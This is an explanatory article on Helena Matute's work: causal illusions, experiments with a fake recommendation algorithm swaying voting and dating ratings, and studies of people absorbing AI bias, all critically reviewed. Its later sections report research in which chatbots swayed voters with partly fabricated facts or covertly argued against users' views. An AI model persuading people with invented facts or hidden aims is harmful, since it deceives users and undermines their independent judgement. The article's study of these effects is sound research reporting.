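# Helena Matute's public warnings about artificial intelligence in Spanish media

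## Who Helena Matute is and why Spanish media ask her about AI

Helena Matute is an experimental psychologist who studies how people learn, and why they so often learn things that are false. She holds a chair at the University of Deusto in Bilbao and leads its experimental psychology laboratory, Labpsico. For most of her career she worked on superstition, pseudoscience and the errors of judgement behind them. More recently she has also turned to artificial intelligence (AI). She has told the Spanish public that algorithms can manipulate people, that people adopt the errors of biased systems, that power is concentrating in a few companies, and that AI needs regulation.

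Her older papers are about associative learning, the study of how animals and people learn to link events. In 2001 she was still publishing experiments on how cues compete to control the behaviour of rats. According to her biography on Mapping Ignorance, a popular science site for which she has written two articles on causal illusions, she has been a visiting researcher at the universities of Minnesota, Ghent, Sydney and Queensland.

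General readers are more likely to know her from her book *Nuestra mente nos engaña* ("Our mind deceives us"), whose subtitle refers to the biases and cognitive errors "that we all make". The newspaper El País published it in 2018 in its neuroscience and psychology collection, according to a reading note from the National University of La Plata (UNLP) in Argentina. The blurb on the audiobook service BookBeat describes the human mind as a marvel but nowhere near as precise and rigorous as a computer, though Matute now spends much of her time on the errors of computers.

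A cognitive bias is a systematic error of human judgement, which most people make in the same direction. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, averaging their guesses largely cancels out random errors, but not a bias they share. Anyone who knows the bias can also predict whether they will guess too high or too low.

### The causal illusion

The bias Matute has studied most is easiest to see with numbers. In a hypothetical group of forty people with the same illness, twenty take a remedy and twenty take nothing. Sixteen people recover in each group.

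| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Took nothing | 16 | 4 | 0.8 |

Psychologists express the relation with an index, Δp ("delta p"), which is the recovery rate with the remedy minus the recovery rate without it:

Δp = 16/20 − 16/20 = 0

The remedy made no difference, yet many people who see a run of cases like these judge that it works. This is the causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews twenty years of the team's experiments and uses the same recovery rate with groups of a hundred.

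In the usual experiment, a volunteer plays a doctor and sees records of fictitious patients on a screen one at a time, typically 40 to 50 in all. Each record shows whether the patient took the drug and whether they got better. At the end, the volunteer rates the drug from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective). When Δp is zero, the correct rating is 0, but volunteers often rate the drug well above that.

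The illusion is stronger when recovery is common. Volunteers believe more in a worthless drug when 75 per cent of patients get better whether or not they take it than when 25 per cent do. Matute and her co-authors give the example of back pain, which often clears up without treatment and for which alternative practitioners provide 40 per cent of primary care in the United States.

It also grows when many people take the remedy. If thirty of the forty patients take it and 24 recover, while ten go without and eight recover, both rates are still 0.8 and Δp is still zero. But the volunteer now sees 24 people who took the remedy and got better, instead of 16, and has only ten untreated patients to compare them with. People tend to create this imbalance themselves. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, the researchers let high school students decide, patient by patient,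 whether to give the drug. They noted that participants in such tasks give it too often by default, and so learn little about what happens without it.

Matute says people are built this way because the habit is useful. In an undated interview with the Basque science website Zientzia.eus, *To combat false convictions, it is essential to foster scientific thought*, she explained that people look for the cause of an accident or illness so that they can avoid a repeat, and much of the time the cause they find is the real one. But they rarely ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. Somebody feels ill, takes a pill, feels better the next day and credits the pill, when a night's sleep might have done as much. She says the subject of the illusion varies by culture, but the mechanism is the same everywhere. Alternative remedies benefit from the illusion because they usually have no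 direct side effects that would give patients a reason to doubt them.

She had made a related argument in the Bilbao newspaper El Correo, in an article that the bulletin El Escéptico Digital reprinted in 2013. Matute (2013) used a software metaphor to describe two modes of thinking. One is fast, automatic, emotional and prone to error, and comes factory-installed after millions of years of evolution. The other is rational and slow, takes effort, does not start up by itself, and has holes that people must keep patching. She made the same claim to her colleagues in *Illusions of causality at the heart of pseudoscience* (Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo, 2011), which proposed that causal illusions come from the normal working of the mind as it tries to connect causes with effects, not from stupidity or personality.

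The evidence supports "anyone can make this error" better than "everyone makes it", though. Matute herself told Zientzia.eus that people with depression are an exception, because they are more likely to notice that an outcome does not depend on them. Her laboratory's explanation is that they act less, and so see more often what happens when they do nothing. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023) also disputes how the illusion is measured. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct answer is 0, so a hesitant or careless volunteer can only err upwards, and every such error looks like an illusion. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the effect but a weaker reason to doubt its existence, since the same paper accepts that researchers have replicated the illusion in a variety of tasks.

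Matute told Zientzia.eus that blaming people for false beliefs is a mistake and that the remedy is to teach them to think scientifically. For her, this means doubting a claim until somebody has tested it, and it does not require knowing a lot of science. Her group had run a programme with teenagers that partly reduced the illusion.

### From human error to algorithms

Algorithmic bias is a systematic error in the output of an AI system, often learned from its training data. Engineers train many systems on records of past human decisions. If those decisions are biased, the system learns the bias and repeats it in every new case. The University of Deusto's press office gave roughly this explanation in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a press release of 3 October 2023. TodoELE's *Observatorio IA*, a collection of AI material for teachers of Spanish, also carries the text.

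On 2 November 2022, the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB published a video of Matute with the researcher Jordi Camí, *The biases of artificial intelligence* (2022), and announced her subject as the "cognitive biases of artificial intelligence". The phrase blurs the difference between cognitive and algorithmic bias, since a program that ranks job applicants has no mind to be biased in the psychologist's sense. But it does point to a connection between the two halves of her career. A biased algorithm and a biased person both err in a consistent direction, and the algorithm's error may come from the people who built it or whose decisions trained it.

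Her publications show roughly when she made the move. She had been interested in machines since at least 2004, when she wrote an article on what natural learning could contribute to artificial learning, but for years the experiments still focused on human error. *La Ilusión Causal* (Yarritu, 2012), a doctoral thesis that Matute directed, examined the causal illusion as a possible origin of superstitious belief. In 2017 she and three colleagues published work on training internet users to spot fraudulent websites and messages, which still concerned human error, but in people whom others were trying to deceive online.

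The change came in 2021, when Agudo Díaz and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, tested whether algorithms can persuade people whom to vote for and whom to date. That year Matute and two other colleagues also examined automated job alerts in the Spanish market for gender bias. Two more theses under her direction followed this line. Agudo Díaz, in *La influencia de los algoritmos en las decisiones y juicios humanos*, reported experiments on politics, dating and art, and Vicente Holgado (2024), in *Herencia del sesgo*, studied how the biases of AI affect human decisions. On 13 March 2025 the University of Deusto announced that Vicente's thesis had won a university prize (*Lucía Vicente receives the Ignacio Ellacuría Extraordinary Prize*, 2025). The announcement, which came from a press office, made the very broad claim that nobody had previously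 studied by experiment whether people also learn from their interaction with AI.

Matute continued to study causal illusions after she began studying AI. In 2023 she published papers on whether a higher price makes a useless drug seem more effective and whether scarcity affects the causal illusion. She also reused her earlier methods in the work on AI errors, where volunteers again judged invented patients with an invented disease, this time with advice from a computer.

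Computer scientists who worry about algorithmic bias usually want to repair the system or its data. Matute is a psychologist who has spent decades watching people misjudge worthless pills, so her warnings also concern what users do with a wrong answer.

### Where she speaks to the public

Matute entered the Spanish media through her work on pseudoscience. Like other science popularisers, she has written for the regional press (the El Correo article), popular science sites and El País's book collection. She has also given interviews, such as the one at her laboratory for Zientzia.eus, and recorded conversations like the CCCB video. That video came out four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so she was talking to a general audience about biased AI before newspapers covered the subject widely. These examples leave out radio, The Conversation España and the science news agency SINC, and they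 don't show how often the national dailies quote her.

Matute also speaks about AI at university events, where her audience is smaller and more captive. The University of Burgos reported on her lecture "Artificial intelligences in a world of humans", which closed a programme for its doctoral students. She began by setting aside film robots, which she considered very far off, and turned to systems that already record people's activity and use the data to predict what they will do. She expected benefits in medicine and in care for old people who live alone, but problems for jobs. Her main request was that psychologists, lawyers, sociologists and others join engineers in discussing these issues. The report is undated, so the lecture can't be used to trace how her views changed, but its tone is not alarmist.

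### How the Spanish press covers AI

She had good reason to begin with the robots. De Lara (2022), in *Retos de la divulgación de la inteligencia artificial en los cibermedios españoles*, cites a 2019 survey of 1,500 people in which 62 per cent did not know what AI was and 60 per cent thought it was a robot. De Lara also analysed twenty news items from Spanish-language digital media that contained the term "artificial intelligence", and consulted ten press professionals. De Lara found the coverage shallow, hard for a broad public to follow and poorly connected to daily life. Twenty items are too few to judge a country's press, and De Lara finished the study before ChatGPT existed. Still, this criticism helps to explain the appeal of a source like Matute, whose examples involve pills, voting and dating.

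For a larger study, *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) collected 912 articles from a more excited period in the press, 23 April to 23 May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. The articles came from twelve Spanish newspapers, six that began in print and six that began online. Software with an OpenAI model first tagged 9,408 passages by topic. The researchers then checked the passages with an ethics tag by hand and ended with 344 quotations, which they sorted into fourteen themes.

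The risk that AI destroys humanity and the need for ethical standards shared first place, with 11.5 per cent each. Malicious use came next with 10.1 per cent. Regulation had 7.7 per cent and potential benefits 5.6. González-Arias and López-García conclude that a "technopessimist" outlook, which stresses the technology's dangers, prevailed. They also found that the big technology companies were both the subject of the debate and its leading voices, while politicians, governments and civil society took little part. Matute, a university psychologist who has run her own experiments, is a natural person for journalists to call in a debate led by companies.

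The finding of pessimism is based only on 344 passages about ethics, and people mostly bring up ethics when something worries them. An article on a new translation tool, or a cheerful one about medical scans, could be among the 912 and not affect the percentages. González-Arias and López-García accept that their filter may have missed part of the ethical discussion.

Their list is more useful as a guide to what the worriers feared, and Matute's specialities are hard to find in it. Manipulation comes up under other headings, for instance in a warning that chatbots could prey on children and people with mental health problems. Algorithmic bias is not one of the fourteen themes, but it is mentioned briefly under the transparent use of data, as a subject that technology companies would rather not discuss.

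## The warning that algorithms can manipulate people

Matute warns that AI systems record what people do, that their owners use these records to predict what people will do next, and that anyone who can predict a choice has a good chance of steering it. The Spanish press has rarely reported her making this argument in public, and the clearest versions are in two university lectures and her research.

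Her lecture to doctoral students covered recording and prediction, but the University of Burgos did not report any remarks about steering people. She came closer to that subject in a talk to computer scientists in Madrid on 27 September 2024, which the Universidad Complutense de Madrid announced in *Influencia de la IA en las decisiones humanas* (2024). The message in that notice is milder than "algorithms manipulate you". According to the notice, AI can be very beneficial but can also do a lot of harm, so researchers must test how it influences the people who use it as well as audit the software.

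Agudo Díaz and Matute make the full argument in their 2021 paper on voting and dating. They start from heuristics, mental shortcuts that let people decide quickly but become cognitive biases when used in the wrong place. An algorithm can exploit these shortcuts without the person noticing. Their main example is an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional election, in which Facebook showed people pictures of friends who had already voted. The messages brought some 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 indirectly, which Agudo Díaz and Matute consider enough to tilt any democratic election.

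That conclusion is hasty, because the 340,000 extra voters were about half of one per cent of the users involved, and the messages urged people to vote without favouring a candidate. To tilt an election, a company would have to aim such messages at one side's supporters. Agudo Díaz and Matute's complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. The two psychologists objected that internet companies run experiments on millions of people without their informed consent and keep the results to themselves, while academics work slowly and with small samples, and they wanted some public evidence.

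### Four experiments with an algorithm that did not exist

They compared two kinds of influence. Explicit persuasion openly recommends an option, such as by telling someone that a candidate suits them. Covert persuasion influences people without telling them, such as by showing one option more often than the others.

The volunteers believed that an AI system was advising them, but Agudo Díaz states in her thesis that there was no such system. Each volunteer answered some dummy personality questions and received a "personalised" report, which was vague and identical for everyone. The trick dates from a classroom demonstration by the psychologist Bertram Forer in 1949. Most volunteers rated the algorithm as moderately to highly accurate, and the average rating was 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 9.

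In the first experiment, 441 people recruited through Twitter looked at 32 portraits of invented politicians for one second each, supposedly so that the system could learn their preferences. They then saw eight new candidates "from another country" for two seconds each and rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to vote for them. For about half the volunteers, four of the eight portraits carried a badge that read "+90% compatibility". The researchers rotated which faces carried the badge, so a candidate's looks could not explain the result.

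The second experiment replaced the badge with repetition. Four faces appeared four times each among the first 32 portraits, and the volunteers later rated them alongside four new ones. This relied on the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have seen before. The researchers mixed the repeated faces with others to prevent boredom, but they did not try to stop anyone from noticing the repetition. The method was "covert" in that nobody explained why the faces were repeated.

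For the third experiment, they switched to dating and recruited volunteers in English through Prolific, a paid research platform. The volunteers rated how willing they would be to message each candidate, and the covert group now saw the favoured faces five times. The fourth experiment tested both kinds of persuasion in both settings.

The table gives the size of each effect as *d*, the difference between the ratings of favoured and other candidates divided by a measure of how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would rarely produce.

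| Experiment | Setting | Volunteers | Explicit persuasion | Covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Politics | 441 | 0.56* | not tested |
| 2 | Politics | 218 | not tested | 0.11 |
| 3 | Dating | 280 | 0.24 | 0.24* |
| 4 | Politics | 202 | 0.49* | 0.26 |
| 4 | Dating | 198 | 0.21 | 0.41* |

In the first and third experiments, some volunteers received no recommendation of either kind, and they showed no preference for the favoured faces.

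Agudo Díaz and Matute concluded that explicit persuasion works for political candidates and covert persuasion for dating partners. The claim about candidates is well supported, since the badge had a medium-sized effect on voters in two experiments. The evidence that the two settings differ is weaker. In the third experiment, the badge and the repetition had effects of the same size, but only the repetition's effect was statistically significant. In the fourth, covert persuasion of voters was counted as a failure with an effect size of 0.26, slightly larger than the 0.24 counted as a success with daters.

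A direct test of the contrast is better evidence than a list of which results were significant. In the fourth experiment, that test was significant but the effect was small (*p* = .018, where *p* is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real difference). In the third, the equivalent test was not significant (*p* = .087). The researchers also did not preregister any of the four experiments by filing their predictions and analysis in advance. Still, every effect in the table points towards the favoured faces, so the safest reading is that both methods shift ratings a little, and that the more effective method may depend on the decision.

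Agudo Díaz and Matute offered an explanation, which they labelled as speculation. People may see choosing a politician as a fairly objective matter, on which they welcome a computer's advice, and choosing a partner as a matter of taste, on which they would rather ask a friend. Open advice from an algorithm would then put daters off, while repetition would influence them without raising those objections. This explanation fits earlier research on when people accept advice from algorithms, but it fits the experiment less well, because participants who had two seconds to judge a stranger's face were not making an objective political decision.

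### How the press told it

The journal's publisher, PLOS, issued a press release on 21 April 2021 with a careful headline, *AI algorithms can influence people's voting and dating decisions in experiments* (2021). SciTechDaily's *Researchers Warn* (2021) ran the same release ten days later but dropped "in experiments" from the headline. *Algorithms may be influencing who you date and who you vote for* (2021), from Scimex, a news service for journalists, suggested that the finding might apply to readers' own lives, and its summary described the four experiments as "two online surveys".

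Vida Celular (2021), a Brazilian site about mobile phones, reported that AI can manipulate decisions, though it told readers that the personality quiz was fake. The Australian site The New Daily opened by saying that "damned algorithms" have been working to control people's thoughts and feelings since the smartphone arrived. It also described a rival candidate with a compatibility score of 40 per cent, a detail not in the paper. The French trade publication ActuIA was more restrained, framing the matter as a question. None of these outlets is Spanish, so they are evidence of how foreign media covered the study, not of what Matute's home audience read.

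Not all of the exaggeration came from journalists. In a joint statement carried by Scimex, Agudo and Matute argued that if their crude algorithm could persuade people, the more sophisticated ones people use every day "should certainly be able to exert a much stronger influence". "Certainly" is far too strong, because they had not measured the influence of any real algorithm.

### From invented faces to real votes

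The experiments tested only the last step of the warning. They did not record the volunteers' past behaviour or predict their choices, and the "compatible" candidates were not matched to individual volunteers. A false claim of compatibility, or a few extra glimpses of a face, changed the ratings. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because this kind of influence needs no personal data. But it also means the study cannot support the claim that algorithms get their power from data collection.

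Later work casts some doubt on that claim. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four types of persuasive AI. All four changed people's attitudes and shifted support towards candidates who shared the view being promoted. But messages tailored to the individual were not much more persuasive than a generic text. Personal data may matter more in a feed that learns which posts hold a person's attention, but the assumption that a better profile brings much greater influence still needs evidence.

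Real voters also usually know a candidate's party. Agudo Díaz and Matute accept that party is probably the strongest influence on a vote, and they left it out to isolate the effect of the recommendation. They claimed that algorithms can influence preferences when all else is equal, and did not expect theirs to convince a committed left-winger to vote for the right. All else is rarely equal in an election, though it comes closer for undecided voters or in a contest between little-known candidates of the same party.

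They also answered the objection that the task had no real consequences. They said that any lack of engagement would affect all conditions equally and so could not explain why people preferred the favoured candidates. This is a sound defence of the effect's existence, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is outside the laboratory, since people may follow a badge more readily when nothing depends on the answer.

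Researchers have since had AI chatbots talk with voters about real candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and it also worked on people with strong party loyalties. This partly answers the objection about invented faces, because it shows that AI can shift preferences between politicians whom people already know. But the method was very different from a badge or a repeated photograph, since the chatbots argued with voters using both real and fabricated facts. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) also notes that all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

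### What the chatbots of 2026 add

The most impressive evidence of AI's persuasive power comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations. The 19 canvassers came from a British firm and had a median of about 10,000 previous conversations. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more. The AI was also about three times as effective at getting people to donate real money, so it affected behaviour as well as reported opinions.

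This supports Matute's prediction that better systems would be far more persuasive than her imaginary one, though not in the way she had in mind. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to how much information it supplied. The social scientist Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, a chatbot manipulates people if it invents its facts, but not if it persuades them with accurate ones. The "+90% compatibility" badge was also manipulation, even though it was explicit, because the number was made up. Matute's paper uses "persuasion" and "manipulation" almost interchangeably, and her warning would be clearer if it distinguished them.

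The best test of covert persuasion so far is a field experiment from November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

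Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The one open conversation moved it by 21.

The result fits Matute's own political experiments, where the open recommendation worked and the covert one had no statistically significant effect. It is strong evidence against the more frightening version of her warning, that a machine can change people's politics without their noticing. Velez and colleagues add that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election trials, similarly told AIhub that the bots can only persuade people who engage with them.

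This reassurance doesn't fully apply to the search engines and social media feeds that Matute was worried about in 2021. The covert chatbot depended on its user to raise the subject, but these systems select what people see every time they use them. Even a shift of 1 point can matter if it occurs across millions of people before a close vote.

Even so, a technology this persuasive should have left some trace in politics by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that the laboratory results carry over to the outside world and reported finding none. This is weak proof that they don't, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says such manipulation is already common.

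Agudo Díaz and Matute called for a public discussion of who should own the data and for people to learn not to follow algorithms blindly. Recent research gives the second proposal some support. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) states its experimental result in its title. Findings on simple warnings are mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. It tested this on British policy issues chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, the same kind of warning made no detectable difference. The AI lost much of its effect only when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

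## The warning that people take on the errors of AI

An AI system that learns from people's past decisions can copy their mistakes. Matute and her doctoral student Lucía Vicente argue that people who use a biased system also pick up its errors and keep making them after they stop using it. They call this the inheritance of bias. If those people's decisions are then used to train another system, it can learn the same errors. The University of Deusto called this a "dangerous loop" in its October 2023 press release.

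In her thesis, Vicente Holgado illustrates the danger with an imaginary intensive care unit where an AI system estimates each patient's risk of dying and wrongly treats ethnicity as a predictor. Two patients with similar medical histories and the same real risk receive different scores, and the one with the lower score does not get the specialist care they need. A doctor who believes the scores are accurate gradually adopts the same bias. Even if the hospital discovers the fault and withdraws the system, the doctor may continue to judge patients by their ethnicity.

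### From people to machines

The title of a 2022 article by Martínez, Agudo Díaz and Matute, *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, states the first half of the loop, that AI contains human biases. The same idea appears in Elhuyar's *Artificial intelligence at stake*, an undated Basque popular science magazine feature that includes an interview with Matute. Another contributor noted that systems trained on human writing had shown sexist tendencies, and blamed the data rather than the systems.

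In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how strongly a machine picks up a human bias. They showed 50 volunteers sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the volunteers answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on the volunteers' 5,000 answers. The network answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

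The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers that leaned 3 percentage points towards "more sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it labelled every set "more sad". A program that finds no other pattern in its examples can still do slightly better than chance by always giving the more common answer. Human decisions are therefore most dangerous as training data when they are both biased and inconsistent.

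### From machines to people

The second half of the loop was the new part of the University of Deusto experiments that Vicente and Matute published in 2023. Volunteers diagnosed an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from pictures of invented tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the volunteers learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and the other half learned that a majority of light cells did. The majority colour ranged from 80 per cent of the cells, which was very easy to judge, to 60 per cent, which took more care. Everyone practised first, and Vicente and Matute left out the results of anyone who twice failed to get at least five out of six practice pictures right.

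Some volunteers then saw a label, "positive" or "negative", above each picture. They believed the labels were advice from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. In the first two experiments, 50 of the 60 labels were correct. The ten wrong labels were all on pictures with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light cells, so the errors were systematic. In the first experiment, the researchers kept these pictures out of the first ten so that volunteers would have time to start trusting the advice.

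The table shows how often volunteers misclassified the pictures that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (169 people) | With AI | 19% | none |
| 1 | Alone | 6% | none |
| 2 (199 people) | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 (197 people) | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

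Error rates on all the other pictures were 5 per cent or lower in every group. People could do the task well without help, so the wrong labels caused the mistakes.

The first experiment, on psychology students, tested only whether people follow biased advice while they can see it. The second, on online volunteers, added 25 pictures for everyone to judge without the AI's advice. Those who had worked with the AI made more than three times as many errors on the critical pictures as those who had never seen it. Vicente and Matute also included five new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. Volunteers who had used the AI put an average of 2.91 of the five in the category that the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.15 for the others. The difference is small, but it suggests that the error spread to cases on which the AI had never given advice.

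In the third experiment, everyone did the task both alone and with the AI's advice, in one order or the other. Vicente and Matute expected people who first did the task alone to be harder to mislead. But these volunteers misclassified 7 per cent of the critical pictures on their own and 37 per cent once the AI began to advise them, the same rate as people who had started with the AI.

Noticing the AI's mistakes didn't help much either, as many people who noticed them still followed its advice. In the second experiment, 58 per cent of the AI group said they had detected errors in the advice, and in the third, 81 per cent of all volunteers did. More people may have noticed in the third experiment because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the pictures instead of a sixth.

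However, volunteers in the second experiment who had used the AI still got 82 per cent of the critical pictures right after it was removed. Individual error rates also varied so much that their standard deviation was larger than the average. This suggests that many volunteers made few or none of these errors, while others repeated the AI's mistake on many pictures. "People inherit the biases of AI" fairly describes the difference between the groups, but probably not most of the individuals in them.

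### What the volunteers had learned

Vicente and Matute considered two explanations for the errors that remained. Volunteers who had relied on the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully at the pictures again. Or they may have learned from the AI to classify pictures with a narrow majority of light cells the opposite way from the instructions. Vicente and Matute lean towards the second explanation, because slow readjustment should wear off and would not explain the answers to the new, evenly mixed pictures. Their third experiment supports this view, since errors barely fell after the AI disappeared. But in the second experiment errors fell by about half, as one would expect if inattention were part of the problem.

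The volunteers may also have been less foolish than their results suggest. They were working on an unfamiliar disease with an AI that was right five times out of six, and in the main task nobody told them whether their answers were correct. They could reasonably suspect that the AI was using information about borderline samples that the instructions had left out. Glickman and Sharot similarly call it "perfectly rational" to learn a biased system's judgements if one believes the system is better than people at the task.

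Trust seems to affect whether people take on the AI's errors, though the evidence is not clear. In the first two experiments, the volunteers who made more errors also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate, but this correlation did not appear in the third. Vicente and Matute take the correlation as a sign that trust leads people to comply. Copying the AI could equally lead people to rate it more highly, because a volunteer who copies it rarely sees a disagreement and has little reason to give it a lower rating.

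A bigger gap in the design is that no group received the same wrong advice from a human expert. Students also pick up mistakes from teachers, and junior doctors from senior ones. The Deusto experiments show that people can learn a systematic error from something they believe to be an AI, but they don't show that an AI is a worse influence than a confident colleague.

The volunteers were also not clinicians. They had no medical training, no patients to worry about and no follow-up tests that might expose a wrong diagnosis. Vicente and Matute defend the simplification by arguing that an invented disease removes the effects of prior expertise and lets them study the basic psychology. That is a good reason for the design, but expertise might protect a real doctor from adopting the AI's errors.

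There is some evidence that expertise does not always protect people from biased AI. The 2023 paper cites work by Adam and colleagues in which biased advice strongly influenced both experts and non-experts deciding how to respond to mental health emergencies, although they made those decisions while the advice was present. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites evidence of a lasting influence, a case study by Kwong and colleagues of clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions. The clinicians' way of making decisions changed, apparently because they had guessed the model's criteria. The study describes doctors at work rather than students looking at coloured squares, but one case study cannot establish how common this is.

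### An independent test with a real network

Glickman and Sharot answer some of these objections in the second half of their work, which they ran in London with different tasks and a network they had actually trained.

New volunteers judged the sets of faces. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change their mind. They did so on a third of the trials on which the network disagreed with them. Their first answers also shifted over the experiment, from "more sad" 51 per cent of the time at the start to 61 per cent by the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces, so they could not have been copying it and must have learned to favour "more sad" from earlier trials.

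Glickman and Sharot also tested the effect of seeing other people's answers instead of the network's, a comparison missing from the Deusto experiments. The volunteers' own judgements did not drift when the answers came from people. The network had more influence partly because its answers were more biased than people's and partly because the volunteers thought they came from an AI. When the researchers presented the network as another person, the volunteers ended at 55 per cent, and they ended at the same figure when human answers were presented as an AI's.

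The two sets of experiments used very different methods. Vicente and Matute gave people a clear rule and an easy task, showed the advice beside each picture, and then removed it to see whether it still had an effect. Glickman and Sharot used a difficult snap judgement and asked for the volunteer's answer first to prevent copying, but they kept the network present to the end. Because the results agree despite these differences, they support Matute's warning better than another run of the tissue task would.

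In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, volunteers estimated what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud were going to the right. A biased algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points on average. Volunteers who worked with it absorbed only a small part of the error: they shifted their own estimates by about 2 points, and a group that worked only with this algorithm ended up about 5 points too high. An accurate algorithm reduced volunteers' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Working with an algorithm can therefore also improve people's judgement, a possibility that Matute tends to leave out of her warning.

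The volunteers reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence of the two was the same. This supports Matute's concern about people who think they are immune.

In the last experiment, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men. Volunteers picked the most likely financial manager from line-ups of six people of different races and sexes, before and after viewing these images three at a time, for a second and a half per set. They chose a White man 32 per cent of the time before and 38 per cent afterwards. Volunteers who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Of all these studies, this experiment comes closest to everyday life, because the volunteers received no advice and only looked at images.

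Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of the loop. They trained a network on people's answers and then exposed other people to it, but they did not train a second network on the newly biased answers. Their "snowball effect", in which small errors grow into large ones, is a prediction about further rounds. They also leave open how long the effect lasts.

### How the finding reached the public

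The public account of the Deusto work went furthest beyond the evidence on how long the effect lasts. The University of Deusto told journalists that biased information from an AI "can have a perdurable negative impact on human decisions". Vicente and Matute were no more cautious in the scientific paper, where they wrote that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", and that AI biases "could have the potential to propagate through humanity". But their volunteers moved straight from the assisted phase to the unaided one, and nobody tested them again on a later day. In a version with the same number of pictures, which the two researchers published in 2026, the whole session took about 14 minutes.

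The press release also said that the control group "did not make these mistakes", a minor simplification, since the group made them 5 to 7 per cent of the time. The release was accurate on the main points and clearly stated that the AI, the task and the disease were all fictitious. A Spanish news report published on the same day as the study said that the machine can also infect people with its systematic errors. The metaphor is vivid but no stronger than the paper's language.

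There is little record of what Matute told the press about this finding. The release does not quote her, and her recorded conversation about biased AI at the CCCB took place eleven months before the paper appeared. Her position on how people inherit AI errors is therefore clearest in the papers she wrote with Vicente.

### Whether warnings help

If people take on the errors of AI because they trust it too much, telling them that it makes errors should protect them. Any public warning like Matute's rests on this assumption. In 2026, Vicente and Matute published three experiments that tested it with the same tissue task.

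In the first experiment, the researchers told one group of students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another group the equivalent, that 80 per cent were correct. A third group heard nothing about accuracy. For the other two experiments, the researchers recruited volunteers online and showed some of them a general message that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but had no help from an AI.

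The table again gives the error rates on the pictures that the AI always got wrong. For the second experiment, it averages the rates from two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | AI, told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | AI, told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI, told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |
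| 2 | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

The most encouraging result came from the second experiment, in which the general warning cut errors by nearly half while the AI was giving advice and by about half afterwards. The overall difference between the groups was statistically significant.

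The other two are weaker than the paper's title implies. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between students who had been told "20% wrong" and students who had been told nothing, and it appeared late in the assisted phase. When the students then worked without the AI, the groups no longer differed significantly. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers stress a system's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the students told "20% wrong" never did significantly better than those told "80% correct".

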